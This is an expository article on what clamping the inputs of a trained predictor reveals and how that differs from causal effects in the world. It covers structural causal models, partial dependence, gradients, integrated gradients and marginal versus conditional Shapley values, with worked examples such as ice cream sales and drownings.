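# Model-implied influence and causal structure: what input interventions on a trained predictor reveal

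## A trained predictor and the process that produced its data

Model-implied influence is the change in a trained predictor's output when someone sets one of its inputs to a chosen value. A predictor is a function f that maps input values to a predicted outcome, such as a regression line, a forest of decision trees or a neural network. Analysts call it a black box when they work only with its inputs and outputs. Setting an input and recomputing the output is called an input clamp. Clamping takes very little compute, so people routinely use it to find out which inputs matter to a model. The result is a causal fact about the software, which may or may not match what would happen if someone changed the corresponding thing in the world.

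Take a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example to make the basic point: move the sales input from low to high and the predicted number of drownings rises, yet selling more ice cream drowns nobody. Hot weather sells ice cream and also sends people into the water. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that on one stretch of coast a cool week brings 1,000 ice creams sold and 2 drownings, and a hot week brings 3,000 and 6. The formula

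forecast drownings = 0.002 × sales

then fits every week on record without error. Clamp sales to 3,000 in a cool week and the forecast goes from 2 to 6. Hand out free ice cream in a cool week until 3,000 have gone, and 2 people drown, as before. The formula is a perfectly good forecast. It is just a different system from the coast.

### Describing the process in the world

To work out what free ice cream would do, an analyst needs an account of how sales and drownings come about. The usual form for it is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term for everything left out. For the coast, with the noise set to zero and Heat equal to 1 in hot weeks and 0 in cool ones, the equations are:

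Sales = 1,000 + 2,000 × Heat

Drownings = 2 + 4 × Heat

A causal graph of these equations has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation, so here Sales ← Heat → Drownings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that the graph holds less information than the equations, since it shows which variables depend on which but not the form of the dependence. Leaving out an arrow from Sales to Drownings asserts that ice cream sales do not cause drownings, and records of sales and drownings alone cannot confirm that.

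The same article uses a gas grill to show what makes such equations causal. The gas level equals the knob setting, provided the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone has pressed the igniter, and the meat cooks to the level of the flame. With the knob at high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low by a route that bypasses the knob and the igniter, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = low" and leave the other equations alone. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays high because changes pass only from causes to effects.

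That replacement is a do-intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). *Estimating Causal Effects in Gaussian Linear SCMs with Finite Data* (2026) uses the standard definition of P(y | do(z)) as the probability that Y = y after deleting the equations for Z and substituting Z = z in the rest. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | z) is the probability that Y = y among cases in which Z happened to equal z.

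The two can differ greatly. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and, separately, a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days both chances are 10%. She therefore gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. A predictor trained on her diary would correctly give those figures. But if she makes herself eat or skip a banana, the chance of a migraine is 26% either way (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), because whether she eats one is no longer evidence of a deficiency.

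The calculation works only if the other equations stay the same when one of them changes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and warn that real systems sometimes violate it. For example, giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or how anyone measures the outcome. The intervention must also be well defined. Their example of a poorly defined one is obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, as a cause of heart disease. Diet, surgery and wasting illness all lower the index, but nobody expects them to have the same effect on the heart. Clamps avoid both problems, which is partly why they are so convenient and so easy to over-interpret. Typing 24 into the body-mass field of a risk calculator is a single well-defined operation, and it leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

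The estimand is the exact quantity that a method should find. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in a sociology journal, urges researchers to state it in terms that exist outside any statistical model. Wang and colleagues discuss a job-training programme that better educated and more motivated people are more likely to join. A report could use "the effect of training" to mean any of three estimands. The first is the average employment outcome if everybody enrolled minus the average if nobody did. The second is the effect on the people who actually enrolled, which can be a different number. The third is the difference in average outcomes between those who enrolled and those who did not, which mixes the effect of the training with the effects of education and motivation.

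An estimand is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. For a causal effect, this means that any two structural causal models that share the assumed graph and give the same probabilities for everything observed must also give the same effect. The effect of ice cream sales on drownings at the coast is not identifiable if the records hold only those two variables and the assumed graph allows both an unrecorded common cause and an arrow from sales to drownings. In one model, heat raises both sales and drownings, and sales have no effect on drownings. In another, ice cream gives swimmers cramp, and Drownings = 0.002 × Sales is the true equation. Both models reproduce the records perfectly, but for a giveaway of 3,000 ice creams in a cool week, the heat model implies 2 drownings and the cramp model 6. Neither more weeks of the same records nor a better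 predictor would show which is right. Temperature readings could, if the graph meets Pearl's back-door condition and some cool weeks have high sales.

### Grades and hours studied

On paper a regression equation and a structural equation can look identical. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, show the difference with a student whose grade really does arise from

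grade = α + β × (hours studied) + noise,

where the noise has nothing to do with the hours. A teacher who has the grades and wants to guess the hours can run a regression the other way:

hours studied = α′ + β′ × grade + noise′.

Predicting hours from grades is legitimate, because each regression gives the best straight-line forecast from its own input. Suppose an hour of study is worth 5 points, hours vary between students with a standard deviation of 2, and everything else that affects grades has a standard deviation of 10. Then β is 5, and β′ is 5 × 2² / (5² × 2² + 10²), or 0.1. For every ten points above the class average, the teacher should guess one extra hour of study.

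Only the first equation still holds under an intervention. If the student studies an hour longer, her grade rises by 5 points on average, but if the teacher adds 10 points to her grade, her hours of study don't change. A regression summarises how two variables vary together, and either can be regressed on the other. A structural equation has an effect on the left and its causes on the right, so swapping the sides makes a different causal claim, which in this case is false. Wang and colleagues make the same point about systems of equations, which look just like a set of regressions but are structural because they also determine what happens when someone removes or replaces an equation.

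If we clamp the grade input of the teacher's predictor to a value ten points higher, the predicted hours go up by one. This accurately measures the predictor's response, but it has no bearing on how extra points would affect anyone's study habits.

Larger predictors have no equivalent of a regression line's coefficient, whose meaning can at least be debated. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows an imaginary researcher who wants to predict the mathematics grades of students in Portuguese schools. Her first model uses only the grade in Portuguese, and its slope, 0.77, can be read as the strength of the association between the two subjects. She then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes, which cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. The network's weights don't correspond to anything identifiable in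 the school, though its inputs still do, as the age field holds a student's age. To learn about students from this network, she therefore has to treat it as a whole, and clamping its inputs is an obvious way to start.

### True features and program inputs

One difficulty is that the same words describe both a predictor and the process that produced its data. "Sales" can mean ice creams sold or a number in a column. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, avoid this ambiguity by giving each feature two symbols. X̃₁, …, X̃ₙ are the true features of an object, and X₁, …, Xₙ are the copies fed to the program. Each copy normally equals its original, but the program computes its output, Y, from the copies alone. A footnote specifies that Y is the system's output, not a property of the external world.

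For the coast, the graph before any clamp has two branches, both starting from heat:

Heat → true sales → sales input → forecast

Heat → drownings

The forecast matches the drownings because both go back to the weather. A clamp removes the arrow from true sales to the sales input and puts a chosen number there instead:

Heat → true sales

Sales input (set to 3,000) → forecast

Heat → drownings

The clamp changes nothing upstream of the cut or on the branch that leads to drownings. It is a genuine do-intervention on a variable inside the computer. Giving away ice cream cuts a different arrow, the one from heat to true sales, and the new sales figure then reaches the program in the normal way.

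| | True sales | Sales input | Forecast | Drownings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool week, nothing changed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Hot week, nothing changed | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Cool week, input clamped to 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Cool week, 2,000 extra given away | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 2 |

The clamp and the giveaway produce the same forecast, so the clamp correctly shows what the predictor would output after a real giveaway. That output would be wrong because an input of 3,000 had only occurred in hot weather. With several inputs, a clamp may not even show what the predictor would output after a real change, because changing one real feature may change others that depend on it, whereas a clamp leaves the remaining inputs as they were.

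The double notation lets Janzing and colleagues compute the effect of a clamp knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. They don't need to know how the true features affect each other, or even whether the thing predicted is itself a cause of the features. In medicine, it often is. For example, an infection causes a fever, but a diagnostic program computes its diagnosis of infection from the temperature reading. Editing the reading changes the diagnosis without affecting the patient's illness.

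### What people mean when they ask whether an input matters

Zhao and Hastie, drawing on earlier work by Jiang and Owen, distinguish three notions of variable importance: a variable's impact on the fitted function, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and the change in the real outcome after an intervention on the variable. They count only the last as a question about science, and the other two as questions about prediction.

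Auditors want to know what the program does, for example, whether an image classifier relies on the object or on the background. Cheng and colleagues argue that a classifier that depends mostly on style or background does not deserve trust. Auditors can answer this sort of question directly with a clamp, and they need no theory of the world to interpret the result.

Forecasters want to know what they can infer from an input. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, gives the example of a person who sees clouds and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The person needs only the chance of rain, so it makes no difference whether the clouds cause the rain or merely come with it. An input can be informative in this way even if a particular program doesn't use it. If the coastal predictor were given a thermometer reading as a second input, training could well produce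 a program that uses only the temperature. Clamping sales would then leave the forecast unchanged, although the sales figures still separate hot weeks from cool ones perfectly.

Policymakers ask what would happen if they changed the real process. In the companion example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an official facing a drought considers paying for a rain dance, and the decision depends on whether dancing brings rain. Answering that question takes more than forecasting does. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an applied ecology paper, explains that researchers need only enough observations of two things to establish that they go together, but to predict the effect of an intervention they need either an experiment or the tools of causal analysis, beginning with a structural causal model.

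Scientists increasingly use trained predictors to look for both associations and causes. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that research on interpreting models often conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon it models. Their method is for the second purpose, and they note that without further assumptions it reveals only associations.

Confusing these questions can lead to deaths. Zhao and Hastie recount a case from 2015 in which Caruana and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The rule accurately described how the model made predictions, and it also matched the hospital records, because an existing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Without that care their risk might have been much higher, so a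 hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit could have turned away the patients who most needed a bed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes from formal results about such systems that using a model in treatment decisions is itself an intervention, and that developers should give its effects on treatment and patients more weight than its predictive accuracy.

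## What clamping an input measures

For a case x, which is a list of input values, the model-implied influence of clamping input i to a new value x* is

f(x with input i set to x*) − f(x)

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a standard dataset of Boston house prices. The example raises one district's average number of rooms per home from 6.54 to 7.54 and keeps the crime rate, the tax rate and all other inputs fixed. The change in the predicted price is the influence of one extra room on the forecast for that district. For a categorical input, the analyst picks a reference category and records how the prediction changes on switching from it to each of the others.

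### Curves, averages and gradients

Several other common measures build on this difference, and they can give very different answers. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, use a rule with three inputs that makes this easy to see:

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × [x₃ ≥ 0]

The bracket equals 1 if x₃ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Raising x₂ by one unit therefore raises y by 5 when x₃ is zero or more, and lowers it by 5 when x₃ is negative. The measures for x₂ below are computed for a predictor that has learned this rule exactly, a case with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.3, and a dataset in which all three inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

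| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp in one case | f(x with x₂ set to 0.8) − f(x) | 4.1 − 1.1 = 3 |
| Individual conditional expectation curve | f(x with x₂ set to v), for every v in the range | 0.1 + 5v |
| Partial dependence curve | Average of the individual curves over all cases | 0 at every v |
| Average difference between two settings | Partial dependence at 0.8 minus partial dependence at 0.2 | 0 |
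| Gradient | Slope of f with respect to x₂ at x | 5 |

An individual conditional expectation curve repeats the clamp over a range of values for a single case. Subtracting its height at some reference value turns it into a plot of clamp effects measured from that reference. The partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average over all N cases in the data:

PD(v) = (1/N) × [f(v, other inputs of case 1) + … + f(v, other inputs of case N)]

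This is marginal averaging, which is only one way to treat the other inputs. Under further assumptions, the same formula also gives a causal effect in the world.

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from their rule, with added noise, and trained boosted decision trees on them. The partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered, but the individual curves formed an X, with some rising steeply and others falling. The same pattern appeared in the Boston data. A random forest's average curve for home age was almost level, but greater age raised the predicted price in many districts with large homes and lowered it in many with small ones.

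The gradient is the change in output per unit of input for a vanishingly small change in the clamped input. It takes little computation in a neural network, but Scholbeck and colleagues recommend using plain differences in output instead. A gradient can misstate the effect of a one-unit change because the function may curve over that distance. It is even less useful for decision trees, whose output is a series of flat steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. However, a difference doesn't show how the output varies between the two points, and a large step is more likely to produce a combination of inputs unlike any in the training data.

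### Why a clamp is a real experiment

To measure a drug's effect on one patient, a doctor would have to observe the same person at the same moment both with and without it. Nobody can do that, so medical trials compare groups and rely on statistics. With a program, the experimenter can observe both outcomes. The argument that the difference between them is a causal effect has three premises:

1. The program is fixed. Its parameters are the same in both runs.
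2. Its inputs alone determine its output. If two runs differ in one input, nothing else can account for a difference in output.
3. The experimenter controls the inputs. The clamped value comes from the experimenter's choice, not from some outside factor that also affects the output.

The difference in output is therefore exactly the effect of the clamp for the case and setting tested. The experimenter needs no random sample or adjustment for confounders. Formal definitions of causal effects usually average over unobserved noise, but *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) drops that average for neural networks because their output is a deterministic function of their inputs.

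Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* why choosing an input counts as intervening and not just observing. An observer can only look up combinations of input values that occur in the data, whereas an experimenter can feed in any combination. They also point out that this is a modest use of causal ideas. The hard part of causal inference is predicting the result of an experiment nobody can run, but anyone with access to the program can run this one.

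The premises fail for some software. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give two answers to the same question, so an experimenter has to either fix the random numbers or average many runs, and that average is a statistical estimate. A program that reads the clock has an input the experimenter may have overlooked. Even when all three premises hold, the result is exact only for the cases tested. A partial dependence curve, for example, is exact for its N cases but is an estimate for the population they came from.

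Sometimes the program is the part of the world someone wants to understand. In an example that Tull and colleagues adapt, a bank uses a program to decide on loans and tells a rejected applicant that he would have been accepted if he had earned £5,000 more and owned two pets. Clamping those inputs correctly shows what the bank would have decided, but it does not show that owning pets makes people repay their debts.

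### What the number depends on

A clamp's result depends on the starting case and on the new value, and a simple function shows how much. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input network that computes

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, but clamping x from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

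| Starting x | Output | Gradient | Change if clamped to 0 | Change if clamped to 1.5 | Change if clamped to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who started at 2 and tried the gradient, 1.5 and 3 would get zero every time, even though the program has no other input. Zeros therefore prove that an input is unused only if the tests cover every possible combination of inputs or someone can rule out the untested ones by reading the code. A single non-zero difference is enough to prove that the program uses the input.

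Sundararajan and colleagues generalize the example into a requirement for any method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. If a case differs from a baseline case in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. Gradients do not meet this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path between 0 and 2 and 0 for the rest, so the credit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the size of the clamp effect.

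With many inputs, the credits add up to the total difference in output from the baseline, so each credit is a share of a joint change and need not equal the result of any single clamp. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that methods whose credits add up in this way, and whose credits for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of each model's credits, may do no better than random guessing at telling whether the output depends on a feature. The uniqueness results for integrated gradients do not remove this problem because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

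Averages over cases also depend on whether the analyst keeps the signs. In the three-input rule, moving x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the output by +3 in half the cases and by −3 in the other half, so the signed average is 0 and the average absolute change is 3. The signed average shows whether raising x₂ tends to raise the forecast. An auditor checking whether the program uses x₂ at all needs the average absolute change, which doesn't show direction.

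### The network as a structural causal model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, described clamping in Pearl's terms. They treated a neural network as a structural causal model in which each layer of units causes the next, then eliminated the hidden layers by substitution, leaving only arrows from inputs to output. For an input xᵢ clamped to α, they defined the average causal effect on the output y as

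E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output when the input is clamped to α. The baseline is the average of that term over all values of α in the input's range, so an input gets zero if the average output is the same for every α. Running the whole dataset through the network for each α would be slow, so the method approximates the first term from the means and covariances of the inputs.

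The definition assumes that inputs do not cause one another, although a hidden factor may affect several of them. Pixels are an example, since painting over one patch of a picture does not change the neighbouring patches. Under this assumption, the other inputs keep their usual distribution when one is clamped, so the first term is partial dependence. The assumption fails for networks that feed each output back in as the next input. For those, the team reran the network on every sequence so that the clamp could affect later inputs.

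One experiment distinguishes the inputs that determine the correct label from those that affect a network's predictions. A small recurrent network was trained on sequences in which only the first three numbers determined the label, and it reached 98.94% accuracy. Integrated gradients gave the third number credit, but the paper's own method assigned it no effect, which looked like a mistake. Each number was then replaced in turn with random values in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. As far as a million trials could show, the network ignored the third number even though the correct label depended on it.

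Later work dropped the assumption that inputs don't affect one another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Education affects people's job roles, but clamping the education input of an ordinary network doesn't change the job-role input, so it measures only education's direct effect on the forecast. They add trained connections between the inputs so that the network computes job role from education and status, and clamping education then changes job role too. This requires an analyst to supply at least part of the real causal graph and assume there are no hidden common causes. The indirect effect they measure exists only in the enlarged network.

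### Features that are not inputs

People often ask about features that the program does not take as inputs. An image classifier receives pixels, but its users want to know whether it relies on a bird's wing pattern or on the lighting. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) observes that changing one background pixel may do nothing, while a different background changes the predicted label. The background is not a single input, so the experimenter can change it only by changing many pixels, and the third premise no longer holds for that feature.

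Google's image-labelling service labelled a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and a similar photograph of a light-skinned person "electronic device". The photographs could have differed in other ways, so the comparison alone does not show that skin colour made the difference. Users then crudely recoloured the skin in the first photograph, and the label changed to "monocular". This was much closer to an experiment, but an imperfect one, because the edit may have changed more than skin colour. Google apologised and revised the system, but said it had no evidence of systematic bias related to skin tone.

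Even claims about the program can be confounded when they concern a described feature, such as wing pattern, rather than the pixels. The pixels determine the output, so the two have no hidden common cause. But a bird's species affects its wings, tail and beak, so the outputs of a classifier that uses only the tail will still correlate with wing pattern.

Sani and colleagues work from correlations without editing any images. They record the classifier's output for each image in a human-annotated set, then apply the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which tests whether variables become independent when others are held constant. The algorithm draws an arrow from a feature to the output if the feature must be a cause, a two-headed arrow if they only share a hidden cause, and an arrow with a circle at its tail if the data fit either explanation. The only constraint the researchers supply is that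 the output does not cause the image's features.

The researchers tested this on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier built to use only vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles still correlated with the output because a horizontal bar made a triangle more likely. Given the settings, among images with no circle, about 55% of those with a horizontal bar should contain a triangle, compared with 12% of those without. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the annotations, as a real annotator might. The algorithm marked vertical bars as a possible cause and connected triangles to the output with a two-headed arrow. Both results were correct, and the arrow was also a sign that a relevant feature was missing.

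The results on real images are harder to check because nobody knows which features the networks used. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, the most stable possible causes of its predictions across 50 resamplings of the data were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia detector with 75% accuracy, the most stable were fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and what radiologists call infiltration. These are sensible features to use, but plausibility is the only test available. The method also assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link rather than effects that cancel out. Its graph does not show the size of an effect.

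Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, edit the image instead. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black", increase its strength in small steps, and record the classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average absolute change in output per step. They check whether the change is systematic by comparing this score with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs.

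One experiment compared three networks trained to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs only, and one on the reverse. When the fur of a light dog was darkened, both biased networks switched their answer and the ordinary one did not. Yet the effect scores for that image were close, at 0.0099 for the ordinary network and about 0.011 for the biased ones. When the fur of all the dark cats in the test set was lightened, the average scores were further apart, at 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. Darkening the dog's background produced scores as low as 0.00006 that still passed the significance test, so passing it is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

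Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the two biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, while the best of six standard methods for highlighting important image regions reached 68% and 67%. The score has an advantage in this comparison because it is calculated from the same series of outputs in which the answer changes.

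A further test used skin images, where coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles. The researchers trained some networks on data in which half of the harmless moles had a patch, then blended patches into pictures of melanoma. A ResNet18 trained this way scored 0.0053, against 0.0006 for one trained without patches, and on average its prediction switched from melanoma to harmless. Because the researchers edited the images themselves, they knew exactly what they had added.

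The difference between the outputs for the original and edited images is as exact as for any other clamp, but it is uncertain whether the edit changed only the named feature. The paper's supplement includes two failed background edits, one that mostly altered the foreground and one that replaced the animal. A score for the background based on either edit would include an effect of the animal. The researchers switched to darkening or brightening the pixels near the edges of the picture, but they still recommend that a person look at the edited images.

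Text has the same problem. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers, often to guide its training. A developer may want to know whether a reward model favours a cheerful tone, but tone is not an input, so the developer asks a language model to rewrite the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal rewrite intractable and accepts approximations. Its formal definition of the ideal lets a changed attribute affect whatever depends on it, but its instructions to the rewriter aim to leave the other attributes alone, so the two correspond to different estimands.

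*RATE* (2024) deals with rewriters that tidy the grammar or shift the style when asked to change only one attribute of an answer. It has the rewriter change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewritten versions. Because both have been through the rewriter, its side effects should largely cancel, provided they are similar in each direction.

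## What values the other inputs should take

Clamping one input in a single case leaves the other inputs unchanged. Averaging over many cases requires a rule for which values of the other inputs to combine with the clamped one. Estimating what a predictor would output if it had only some of its inputs also requires such a rule. Researchers have disagreed for years over which of two rules is right.

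### Marginal and conditional averaging

Suppose an analyst clamps input i to the value v. Marginal averaging, the rule behind partial dependence, combines v with the other inputs of every case in the dataset. Conditional averaging combines v only with the other inputs of cases that already have the value v. With E for the average and a bar for "given that", the formulas are:

Marginal(v) = E[f(v, other inputs)]

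Conditional(v) = E[f(v, other inputs) | Xᵢ = v]

Few cases have exactly the value v if the input is continuous, so in practice analysts average over cases close to it.

One version of the coastal predictor uses a thermometer reading and ignores sales. It forecasts 2 drownings for a cool reading and 6 for a hot one. Half of the weeks are hot.

| Sales input | Marginal average | Conditional average |
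|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 6 |

Marginal averaging gives sales no influence, which is correct for this program. Conditional averaging gives a difference of 4 because weeks with sales of 3,000 are hot weeks. That figure correctly measures how the forecast differs between weeks with high and low sales, rather than the influence of sales on the forecast.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compares conditional averaging to a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. If a predictor computes x₁ + x₂² and x₂ is always close to x₁, the conditional average at x₁ = v is roughly v + v². Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 then seems to add 2 to the output, although clamping x₁ adds only 1. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational", but Apley calls the conditional curve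 a "marginal plot".

### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Most of the dispute has been about Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's payoff among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount that member adds to the payoff on joining the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. To explain a prediction, analysts treat the inputs as the team. The payoff of a group of inputs is the model's output when those inputs have their values from the case in question, averaged over values of the other inputs. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

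Janzing and colleagues use a tiny example to show how much depends on the averaging rule. A program takes two binary inputs and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The two inputs are always equal in the data, and half of the cases have each value. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the payoffs are:

| Inputs held at 1 | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
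| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional averaging, holding x₂ at 1 restricts the average to cases in which x₁ is 1 too. The unused input therefore adds 1/2 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second:

Credit to x₂ = ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

Under the marginal rule, the input that the program doesn't use adds nothing in either order, so its credit is 0. The input that the program uses gets a credit of 1/4 under the conditional rule and 1/2 under the marginal rule.

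Conditional averaging gives x₂ credit even though the program never reads it. This does not violate Shapley's axiom that a member who never adds to a payoff gets nothing, because x₂ does add to a payoff under conditional averaging.

### Setting an input of a program

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is simply what an intervention on the program's inputs means. For a group of inputs T,

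E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, other inputs)]

Clamping a feature changes only the program's copy of it, so the other inputs keep their joint distribution from the whole dataset, including their correlations with one another. Conditioning on the clamped value would change that distribution. For example, conditioning on a sales figure would shift the distribution of temperature readings, even though editing the program's copy of that figure has no effect on the temperature.

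Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP package in 2017, defined its payoffs by conditional averaging. Because that was hard to compute, they approximated it by marginal averaging, assuming for simplicity that the inputs are independent. Other researchers then tried to approximate conditional averaging more closely. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake because marginal averaging already gave the right quantity.

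They support this with numerical comparisons on linear predictors, in which conditional Shapley values had larger errors. But they define an input's correct credit as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear predictor, so the comparisons add little to the argument.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, makes a stronger complaint. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, and a linear predictor that gives x₂ the weight β₂ and ignores x₁, the conditional credit to x₁ is

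(ρ / 2) × β₂ × x₁

With ρ = 0.8 and β₂ = x₁ = 1, the input that the predictor ignores gets a credit of 0.4. Rozenfeld shows that conditional Shapley values for two inputs average the credits under two causal assumptions, that x₁ affects x₂ and that x₂ affects x₁. He concludes that the method infers causation from correlation. This objection is fair if you read the credits as effects, but weaker if you read them as information, because a conditional average is a good summary of what the predictor tends to output when x₁ has a given value.

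### Proxies and impossible inputs

Defenders of conditional averaging have two main objections to the marginal rule, the first being that it gives the predictor impossible inputs. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal rule, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Almost any value drawn for the third column without regard to the others will differ from that product.

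The other objection is that an input can matter through proxies. The standard example is redlining, in which a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses postal district in a segregated city. Clamping race doesn't change the decisions, but few people would accept that as proof that race plays no part in them.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure the influence a feature has through other columns. They alter those columns just enough that they no longer predict the feature, then run the unchanged program on the altered data and record how much accuracy it loses. Like conditional averaging, this method can attribute influence to a feature the program does not use.

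In one test, three columns contained a row number, its double and its negative, so all three held the same information. A decision tree used only the first column and classified every item correctly. An older method, which randomises one column at a time, reduced the tree's accuracy to 50% for the first column and left it at 100% for the other two. The audit by Adler and colleagues gave 50% for the first column and 53% for each of the others. In census data on income, the audit gave equal scores to years of education and a text label for the same thing, while the older method scored them differently.

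This audit is useful if the feature is race and the program decides on loans. It is less useful in the coastal example, where it would show that ice cream sales strongly influence a forecast that does not use them. This is because removing every trace of sales from the thermometer readings would also remove information about the weather. The audit shows that the columns in use carry information about a feature and that the program's accuracy depends on that information. It cannot distinguish a lender who uses postal district as a stand-in for race from one who uses it for some other reason.

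Counting proxies also makes the credits depend on which columns the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this for conditional Shapley values by adding an exact copy of an input. For example, suppose a program multiplies two independent binary inputs, A and B, each equal to 1 half of the time. When both are 1, the output is 1, compared with an average of 1/4, and each input gets a credit of 3/8. If the analyst lists a copy of B as a third input, A's credit rises to 5/12, and B and its copy get 1/6 each, even though the program and its predictions haven't changed. Two fairness audits of the same program could therefore report different numbers because one of them included a redundant column. Under marginal averaging, a copy that the program doesn't use gets no credit and leaves the other credits unchanged.

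### Whether the goal decides

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that marginal averaging suits people who want to understand a particular model, while conditional averaging suits those who want to understand relationships in the data. Their example is a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Body mass index is not an input, so it gets no marginal credit, but it gets conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs the model does use.

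They then tested each rule on a task. The first task used a model that predicts whether borrowers on a lending site will default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in ranked order, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

The second task used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated response to a drug. The response was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so the true causes were known. The predictor was a lasso, a linear model that sets most of its weights to zero. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

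The loan result was nearly inevitable, because its score is the change in output after a series of clamps, and for a linear model the marginal ranking picks out the inputs with the largest clamp effects. The gene result is more informative, but it depends on the lasso. When several genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be a cause. Conditional averaging spreads credit across the whole group again, including both dropped causes and genes that merely correlate with them.

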